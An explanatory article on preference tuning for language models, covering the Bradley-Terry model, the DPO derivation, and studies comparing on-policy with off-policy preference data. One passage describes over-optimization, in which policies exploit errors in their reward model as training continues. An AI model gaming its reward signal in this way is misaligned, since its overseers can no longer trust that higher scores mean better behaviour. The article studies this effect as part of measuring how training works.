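# On-policy and off-policy preference data, and what alignment tuning changes in a language model

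## How preference tuning works and where its training pairs come from

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one that a judge marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). Developers use preference tuning to turn a program that continues text into an assistant whose answers people find helpful, clear and safe. The responses can come from the model being trained, other models or people. Researchers disagree about whether the source of the responses affects what the model learns, and about how much preference tuning changes a model.

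The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other gives similar advice, but it first acknowledges the stress and also suggests picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Neither reply contains an error. If a judge picks the second, warmer reply, the two form a preference pair, and the "chosen" label means only that the judge preferred that reply to the other. In other pairs, both responses may be wrong, and a model can still learn from which one is less wrong.

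### From a base model to a set of labels

The process starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model has learned many facts but hasn't been trained to answer questions. When Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the right name and then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same family of base models, answered in two sentences.

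Part of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model trains on example prompts and responses and learns to reproduce the responses token by token. SFT teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning comes next. In the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, developers used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, then comparisons of responses to tens of thousands of prompts, then reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples for SFT and about a million preference pairs. Preference tuning is now one of several stages. Many recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and several recent ones train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into a final model.

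A label records only which response won, whereas training needs a quantity to increase. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also adopt. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on their scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

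$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a win rate of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. This is a strong simplification, since a single number represents warmth, accuracy, safety and everything else that influenced the judge, and judges do not always agree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes the project behind one of the most widely used preference datasets, reports that Anthropic researchers and the crowdworkers they had hired agreed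 on only about 63% of comparisons.

### Two ways to train on the labels

The older method trains a reward model first. Developers take a language model, usually the SFT model, and add a small final layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. They then adjust $\phi$ so that the chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) scores higher than the rejected response $y_l$ (the loser), by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

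Reinforcement learning follows. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal of this step is the KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

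The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ that the policy itself generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which tuning started. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could start generating responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or generate only a few high-scoring answers.

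Running this loop is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can reach the same goal without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), begins from a known result: for a given reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

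In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But the equation can run backwards and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

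The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

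Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and the loss is an average over them. The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the policy now gives response $y$ to the probability that the reference model gives it.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −3. The policy then gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected response about a twentieth of its original probability. The margin inside the logistic function is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss on this pair is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.693. The pair's weight in the next update has also fallen, from 0.5 to about 0.378, because DPO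 gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

A chosen log-ratio of −1 and a rejected one of −6 would give the same loss. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two log-ratios, which can widen even as both responses become less likely. Lambert reports that this often happens, with the rejected response falling further. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones outside the dataset, and plain DPO has no step where the model generates new responses for a judge to evaluate.

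The KL-regularized objective averages over responses from the policy, $y\sim\pi_\theta$, while the DPO loss averages over the pairs in the dataset. In theory, the two have the same optimum. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that reaching it would require data covering all possible responses and unlimited computation. With finite data, the choice of responses in the pairs can affect the result.

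### Which distribution supplies the samples

The same distinction appears inside the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\log P(y)-\log Q(y)\big]$$

so the distribution written first supplies the samples. Let $P$ be a target and $Q$ the model in training. Forward KL is $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, an average over samples from the target. Reverse KL is $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$, an average over samples from the model. The two generally differ. If only two responses exist, and the target gives each a probability of 50% while the model gives them 90% and 10%, the forward KL is about 0.51 and the reverse KL about 0.37.

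SFT minimizes a forward KL. Its samples are the example responses, and the loss is large wherever the model gives them little probability. Reinforcement learning with the objective above minimizes a reverse KL between the policy and the reward-tilted optimum $\pi^*$, using samples from the policy. The penalty term in the objective is also a reverse KL, but its target is the reference model. Tajwar and colleagues call the reverse direction "mode-seeking" because it lets a model concentrate on some good responses without covering them all.

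### Who wrote the responses, who labelled them, and how old they are

Human preference data usually records people's judgments of text they did not write. For example, in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues' project, crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and saw two candidate replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in conversations about everyday tasks and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from Anthropic, also describes each item in this data as a prompt, two model-generated responses and a crowdworker's label. The crowdworkers contributed only the prompts and their choices between responses. The interface also recorded how strongly they felt, but the developers reduced each choice to a binary label.

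The replies in HH-RLHF also came from more than one model. One early model wrote those in the core set of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons came from a setup that typically generated 16 replies and kept those that a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) scored highest. The last 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness, came from a series of models already tuned on preferences, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

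PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, contains even less human text. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and responses. They then used three of the fine-tuned models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, to answer 44,600 prompts. For each prompt, they generated one response at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, and kept clear responses that differed from one another. Models also wrote most of the prompts, with 63.6% coming from a 70-billion-parameter model and 14.0% from another model. People and an AI system jointly labelled the responses, producing 166,800 preference entries, some of which rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

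UltraFeedback also replaces the human judge with a model. According to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's makers collected responses to each prompt from four of 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored the four responses, according to *UltraFeedback* (2023). A common way to make pairs from such scores is to match the best response with a randomly picked lower one. Lambert credits this dataset with starting the wave of DPO models in 2023, so a good part of what the field knows about preferences comes from GPT-4's scores of other models' responses.

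Some preference pairs are written by humans. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which compares answers to Reddit questions by their upvotes. Other pairs are labeled by a fixed rule, without anyone comparing the responses. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, the chosen response is always GPT-4's and the rejected one comes from the weaker LLaMA-13B.

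| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who or what decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's models, mostly of 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three Alpaca-type models of 7 or 8 billion parameters | People and an AI system jointly |
| Chatbot Arena | About 20 models from many developers | Users of a public website |
| UltraFeedback | Four of 17 models for each prompt | GPT-4 |
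| orca_dpo_pairs | GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B | A fixed rule |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users' upvotes |

Descriptions of these datasets are not always reliable. For instance, Wang and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter model among those that generated PKU-SafeRLHF's responses, but Ji and colleagues used it only for prompts.

The table leaves out the data's age, which depends on the model being trained as well as on the dataset. On-policy data, in the strict sense, are responses sampled from the current version of that model. Everything else is off-policy, including text from an earlier version of the same model. The newest batches of HH-RLHF were close to on-policy for Anthropic in 2022, but they are off-policy for anyone using them to train a different model. People still use the dataset this way. *Suan* (2026) uses 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF for DPO, more than four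 years after crowdworkers labelled them.

Many methods fall between these two extremes. Online training uses the freshest data because it samples new responses as the model changes. The reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE generates a response, uses it for a single update and discards it. PPO, long the standard algorithm for this work, may use a response for several updates, so some of its data are slightly stale. It limits the effect by filtering out responses whose probability has shifted too much. Other methods sample a large batch and train on it for many steps before sampling again. Bai and colleagues followed a slower version of this cycle, replacing their models every week.

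The next case is offline training on a fixed dataset of responses that the starting model wrote. DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, has people label them, and then trains on the labeled pairs. These data are on-policy at the first update and become less so as training changes the model. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote a dataset is unavailable, they reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the data by first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses.

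Mixed datasets are further off-policy. Tülu 3, for example, combines its own model's responses with those of other models in a larger pool. Datasets written entirely by other models, such as UltraFeedback, are further still, and human text such as the Reddit answers is the furthest. Researchers use the terms loosely across this whole range. Lambert notes that in work on preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the responses came from the current family of models. Two papers on the value of on-policy data may therefore have tested quite different things.

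In reinforcement learning, the responses are new, but the reward model that scores them was trained on older pairs, which is why Tajwar and colleagues class the whole procedure as a kind of offline learning. A reward model can also fail on writing unlike its training data. Bai and colleagues describe a test in which their preference models scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the wrong answer by hand, and the preference models had been trained only on model-written text. The team suggests that this difference may explain the error.

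Anyone comparing data sources therefore has to keep the labeller fixed. Replacing HH-RLHF with a model's own scored responses changes who wrote the responses, who labelled them and how old they are, and any of these changes could cause a difference in the result. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by discarding GPT-4's labels for UltraFeedback's responses and using another model, PairRM, to label both those responses and new ones from the model being trained.

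Even with the judge held constant, they found that on-policy data was about three times as effective as the fixed dataset for one model, Llama-3, and only 0.4 times as effective for another, Zephyr. So the answer to the first disputed question, whether the source of the responses matters, depends partly on the model and on when the data is used. The second question is how much preference tuning, or alignment tuning in general (SFT and what follows it), changes a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and tuning selects a format and style for using them. If tuning changes little besides style, then a better source of pairs can improve little besides style, and there would be less reason to expect it to make a model's good behaviour hold up under pressure.

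## The case for training on the model's own responses

Language models trained online, on responses they generate during training, usually end up better than models trained offline on a fixed set of preference pairs. Yet online training usually adds no new information about which responses people prefer. The reward model that scores the new responses was trained on the same pairs that the offline method uses, and no person looks at the new responses. In other uses of reinforcement learning, the online advantage would be unsurprising because new attempts bring new information. A program that learns chess by playing, for example, finds out whether it won each new game, and a fixed archive of old games doesn't contain those results. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, give this difference as the reason the online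 advantage in preference tuning needs explaining.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, reinforcement learning with a learned reward model returns the same policy as an offline method that fits the preference pairs directly. Sampling from a model cannot create new information about what people prefer, and passing the labels through a reward model can only lose some. The theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive, so that every reward function the reward model can represent is the log-probability of some policy, $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The policy that maximizes this reward plus an entropy bonus (a term that favours variety) has probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which is $\pi(y\mid x)$ again, so reinforcement learning finds the policy that the offline method would have found. The paper also proves a version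 with a reference model, where the offline method is DPO. Both results assume perfect optimization. If online training wins in practice, some assumption must fail, and researchers disagree about which one.

### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, built an experiment in which the online and offline arms share a loss function. They used IPO, a relative of DPO, whose loss for one pair is

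$$\big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-c\big)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, as in the DPO loss, and $c$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when the gap equals $c$.

Instead of using human judges, the team trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel the pairs in four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Chatbot Arena. In the offline arm, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on these pairs. In the online arm, they first trained a separate preference model of the same size on the pairs to predict which of two responses is preferred. This model then labelled new responses that the policy generated throughout its training.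 At the end, the golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy.

One training run can look better than another because it has moved the policy further, so the team plotted win rates against the KL divergence from the SFT model. In both the online and offline arms, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal, which is called over-optimization. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often than offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. Online training did better even though the team tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline arm and only one setting for the online arm.

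### Five possible explanations

An online run produces many more distinct responses than a fixed dataset contains, so variety alone might explain its advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. In their original order, the pairs reproduce the online run exactly, because the starting model and every update are the same. When the team shuffled the pairs, few of the responses still came from a policy like the current one. The result was little better than ordinary offline training. Chatbot Arena was probably an exception, where the shuffled data brought the offline policy much closer to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses need to be recent but not strictly current. The experiment is the paper's cleanest evidence that timing matters, because it keeps both the responses and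 the labels constant.

To test whether poor responses in the original datasets also limited offline training, the team used the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, to generate both responses in every pair, and the golden model to label them. Offline training on these excellent pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, leaving it far worse than the policy that generated the data. In theory, offline training should produce a policy somewhat better than the one that generated its pairs. But the theory assumes that the generating policy gives every possible response some probability, and in practice a tuned model gives almost none to most of them.

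Poor classification does not seem to explain why the offline policies wrote worse responses. A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also classify preference pairs by picking the response with the higher log-ratio. The offline policies were less accurate than the separate preference models, peaking at about 70% on the training pairs while the preference models reached 70% to 90%. But the online policies scored just below 50% on those pairs, roughly what guessing would achieve, and they wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

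A policy can become better at classifying responses and worse at writing them. Suppose a model gives the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt a probability of 10% each, and offline training lowers these to 1% and 0.01%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, but about 99% of the time it will write some other response, and the pair contains no information about whether that response is good. Classifying a pair requires only the right order between two given texts, while writing well requires high probability on good responses among all possible ones. Offline training works directly on the ranking of a fixed set of texts and improves the writing indirectly. In online training, each update changes the next samples, so the policy doesn't learn to classify any one dataset well, but the updates always concern texts it is likely to write.

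Tang and colleagues also tested whether the problem came from contrastive losses, which push one response up and the other down. They replaced IPO with plain SFT on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they discuss, but offline training did as well or slightly better on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, shuffled online data also worked about as well as true online training. The value of fresh samples thus depends partly on the loss, and they seem to matter more when the loss pushes responses down.

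The remaining explanation was model size. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed faster on two of three tasks, so variety may account for more of online training's advantage in large models. The results do not show whether the gap between online and offline training would eventually close.

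In a final test of what makes a fixed dataset better, the team paired responses from the SFT model with ones from a partly trained online policy, and responses from the partly trained policy with ones from the finished policy. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which is the model about to be tuned. Larger differences in quality between the two responses did not help by themselves. The original pairs were also hard to beat, but the SFT model had already trained on all the responses in them, so they were close to its own writing.

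These experiments are limited to models from Google's T5 line, mostly far smaller than current assistants, and the golden judge comes from the same line. All prompts came from the training portion of each dataset, so the results do not measure how the tuned behaviour generalizes to new requests. The team matched runs by KL divergence rather than by compute, and online training uses more compute. The main comparison also changes more than the source of the responses, because only the online arm has a separate preference model to label them. Later work has concentrated on that last difference.

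### Pushing responses down

Tajwar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year by sorting methods according to three properties: whether a method samples new responses from the current policy, whether it uses a sampled response for more than one update, and whether it has a "negative gradient", meaning that some updates lower the probability of particular responses.

| Method | Samples from the current policy | Reuses its samples | Has a negative gradient |
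|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online best-of-N (SFT on the highest-scoring of N samples) | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO and IPO | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| SFT on the chosen responses | No | Does not apply | No |

DPO has a negative gradient because its loss falls when the rejected response becomes less likely. REINFORCE and PPO also have one because they compare each reward with an average. A response that scores below the average gets a negative weight, so the update makes it less likely.

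Tajwar and colleagues prove that sampling from the policy and lowering the probability of responses both lead to mode-seeking behaviour, whereas SFT on good responses is "mode-covering". Suppose a target distribution gives two good responses 49% each and a bad one 2%. One model concentrates on a single good response and gives the three 98%, 1% and 1%. Another gives each response a third. Forward KL, which SFT minimizes, is 1.58 for the concentrated model and 0.32 for the even one, because the concentrated model rarely produces a response that is common in the target. Reverse KL is 0.63 for the concentrated model and 0.68 for the even one, because it penalizes producing the bad response a third of the time slightly more than it penalizes almost never producing one of the good ones.

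A model with unlimited flexibility and training time would match the target under either measure. Tajwar and colleagues argue that mode-seeking objectives move probability more quickly onto some of the good responses, while SFT raises the probability of all of them together and leaves much of the old distribution in place.

Training on fresh samples helps more when the reference model rarely writes the responses that the reward favours. In one series of tests, the team trained models to write responses of a certain length. When the reward favoured the shortest possible response, which the reference model rarely wrote, fresher samples gave faster progress and better results. The advantage was larger still when the team skewed the preference data away from the reference model's usual lengths. When the reward favoured the average length in the data, about 203, which the reference model produced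 anyway, the freshness of the samples made almost no difference. The benefit of the negative gradient followed the same pattern. DPO, which uses a negative gradient, clearly did better than training with SFT on the chosen responses in the short-length tests, and the two methods tied in the average-length test.

Real preference data probably resemble the harder case. Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that preferred responses tend to be much longer than those a reference model usually writes. In their test on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, fresher samples also led to higher rewards for a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

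Some reuse of samples is harmless. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because it filters out stale responses. Online best-of-N, which has no such filter, improved with two updates per batch, but heavy reuse made it worse by pulling the policy back towards earlier versions. The team also combined fresh sampling with a negative gradient by running DPO on newly sampled pairs. This beat both offline DPO and PPO in the tests where good responses were rare. They explain that sampling supplies the responses worth comparing, and the negative gradient then gets a stronger signal from each comparison.

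### What the DPO loss leaves open

A negative gradient has a drawback when training adds no new samples. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so values of −5 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3. In the first case, however, the chosen response has become about 150 times less likely than at the start of training, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely.

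In all of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the winning responses in the original dataset became less likely during training, and the fall was steepest in the offline runs. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of both responses for a model with 1.4 billion parameters on AlpacaFarm, but raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to the data, since the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair often come from models of unequal ability and are therefore easier to tell apart. In a simplified problem, the chosen responses became more likely when there were few prompts relative to the model's capacity and less likely when there were many.

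A policy can improve even as this probability falls, as Tang and colleagues' offline policies did relative to the SFT model. The risk is that the lost probability moves to a third response that nobody has compared with anything, which offline DPO has no means of correcting. In online training, that response soon appears among the samples, and if it is bad and the reward model scores it low, the next update makes it less likely. Fresh sampling is therefore useful even when it adds no information about human preferences, because it applies the reward model's existing information to the responses that the policy has started to produce.

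That also fits the shuffling experiment. A shuffled dataset may well contain a correction for a particular bad habit, but the correction can come before the habit forms or long after. With SFT on the winning responses, which has no negative gradient, less probability shifts to unknown responses, and the order of the data mattered much less.

### Better samples lead to better samples

Sampling from the updated model can also make good responses easier to find. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 1% under the starting policy. In eight draws, it appears at least once about 8% of the time, since $1-0.99^8\approx0.08$. If a first round of training raises its probability to 6%, it appears at least once in eight draws about 39% of the time. The next batch of comparisons then contains far more information about it, so the next update can be more accurate.

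Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a theory in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Coverage describes how well the policy that supplies the samples (the sampler) represents the target policy, which is the policy that training aims for. A simple way to measure it is to divide the target's probability of giving each response by the sampler's, and take the largest ratio. Suppose the target gives the response described above with a probability of 60%. If the sampler's probability of giving it rises from 1% to 6%, the ratio for that response falls from 60 to 10. Kim and colleagues use a finer measure, which depends on features of the responses and is never larger than the largest ratio. For both measures, a lower number means better coverage.

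Let $C$ be the worst coverage that training may face, $R$ a limit on the distance between the starting policy and the target, and $\varepsilon$ the error that one will accept at the end. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the numbers of comparisons required are

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

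In offline training, poor coverage multiplies the full number of comparisons needed for a given precision, while in on-policy training it multiplies only a logarithm, because coverage improves after each round. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline formula gives 100,000 comparisons and the on-policy formula 4,900. Both kinds of training still need a first batch of roughly $C$ comparisons, and they have nothing to build on if the good response never appears.

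The theory assumes a simplified type of policy and an on-policy learner that receives new labels, which follow the true preferences, in every round. It explains why a new label is more useful on a fresh response than on an old one, but not the original puzzle, where every label comes from a reward model trained on the old pairs. The theory also does not imply that on-policy data alone is best, because the offline formula above assumes that the pairs come from the starting policy, and a dataset from another model with better coverage would do better. Kim and colleagues also describe a method that draws half of its samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to cover the possible responses evenly. In their theory, this method needs only two rounds.

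Their experiments agree with the main prediction. In a summarization task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model improved over five rounds of on-policy DPO. In each round, it generated two new responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model labelled them. A comparison model trained for five passes on only the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then got worse. Since those pairs came from the same starting model, the test measures the value of refreshing the data, not the difference between a model's own text and another model's.

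Kim and colleagues also tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. The original model won 32.0% of the time. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised this to 41.3%, while on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds. On-policy DPO pulled ahead only in the second round, as one would expect if its advantage comes from improved samples. The off-policy model scored higher on three of the six other benchmarks, including a test of truthfulness, though on one of the three it led by only 0.01 points.

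### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes the advantage of online training to the reward model. People can often tell a good summary from a bad one without being able to write a good one. If the same holds for neural networks, a limited set of preference pairs may be enough to learn how to judge summaries but not how to write them. Online training first fits a reward model to the pairs, then searches for a policy that scores well under it. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward function, whereas offline training has to choose among all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well by coincidence.

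*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports experiments on summarization with Pythia models, using DPO for every training run. The reward models start from the same SFT checkpoint as the policies, are trained on the same pairs and have one extra layer. For each prompt, the online method samples 25 summaries and pairs the one the reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. GPT-4o judges each model's summaries against human-written ones. The results for 1.4 billion parameters are as follows.

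| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% |
| Offline DPO followed by online DPO | 59.3% |

The last row shows that a reward model could still improve the offline policy, even though both had learned from the same human labels.

Further tests support the idea that the reward model's task is easier than the policy's. Reward models predicted held-out labels more accurately than policies did when the researchers used the policies' own probabilities as scores. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of up to 25 summaries about as well as larger reward models did, whereas making the policy larger improved the results. Adding more prompts nearly tripled the online data but brought almost no gain, which counts against the view that extra samples help simply by making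 the optimization easier.

The hypothesis also implies that online training should lose its advantage where judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers tested this first by limiting summaries to two words each, which take hardly any planning to write. A round of online DPO then raised the offline policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Next they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference summary hidden from the model. Judging by this standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. Online DPO changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

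Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, and a starting policy covers them better, so coverage theory also predicts little benefit from fresh samples. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that cannot learn the hidden summaries will give poor labels, and online training on poor labels should fail whether or not the hypothesis is true.

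The paper's argument that on-policy samples have no special value is also weaker than its evidence that the reward model matters. The paper notes that such samples add no information about preferences and that one could, in principle, compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling. But a preference model had labelled every pair in Tang and colleagues' shuffled data, and training on that data with IPO still produced poor policies. A good preference model therefore seems to be necessary for the gain but not always sufficient, and it also has to label responses from the current policy.

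### Getting the benefit without repeated sampling

If the reward model is responsible for much of the gain, developers might capture some of it without generating anything new. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose a method called DP3O that does this. It trains a separate preference model on the fixed pairs and then goes back over the same pairs to estimate how likely each chosen response was to win. DPO treats every label as certain. DP3O replaces that certainty with the target

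$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference model's estimate and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha=0.5$ and an estimate of 60%, the target is 80%. A close call thus pulls the policy less strongly than a clear one, and if the policy is already more confident than the target, the update reverses direction.

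In a controlled test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% after 0.92 hours of training, DP3O 68.0% after 1.55 hours, and three rounds of iterative DPO 72.7% after 2.67 hours. Iterative DPO generates new responses in each round. DP3O closed about half of the gap between the other two methods, although the paper's abstract describes its performance as comparable to that of iterative DPO. DP3O made this gain without new responses, which supports the case for a separate judge. The remaining gap is consistent with a benefit from sampling new responses.

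The same experiments show that a bad reward model can do more damage in online training, where every new round of data depends on it. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO fell to 54.4%, below DP3O's 59.6% but still above offline DPO's 49.1%. With 45% flipped, it fell to 11.3%, below offline DPO's 37.6%.

Another way to save effort is to sample from the starting model once, score the responses and then train offline. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) takes this approach in seven European languages. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts per language, and a reward model scored them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs improved EuroLLM's benchmark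 scores in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points, and avoided the heavy forgetting that followed SFT.

They then repeated the procedure for EuroLLM with responses from another model, aya-3B. The gains reached at most 1.7 points, and many scores stayed flat or fell slightly. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the gains depend on whether the model wrote the data itself, not on how good the data are. The experiment cannot quite separate these two factors, because aya-3B was the only outside source and is a third of EuroLLM's size. When the team trained on all seven languages together, the simple average of the changes was about +0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and +0.2 with aya-3B's, and aya-3B's responses gave the better result in Danish and Italian. Other researchers have found models for which on-policy data did worse than off-policy data.

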